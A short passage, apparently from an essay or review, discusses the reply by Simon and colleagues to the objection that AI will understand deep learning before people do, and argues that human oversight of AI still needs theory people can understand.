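A last objection is that AI systems will understand deep learning before people do, which would make the present effort pointless. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI working alone. They add that overseeing AI systems will require a theory people can understand. As *Quick Paper Review* notes, they also point out that the objection would apply to all human endeavour, not just deep learning theory.

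The forecast about who will make the breakthroughs could easily be wrong, but the argument about oversight doesn't depend on it. An AI system might propose a class of data sources and a proof that networks learn it. A computer could check the proof if the system wrote it in a formal language. People would still need to understand the definition of the class and test whether photographs and text fit it, since no proof about the class can establish that.
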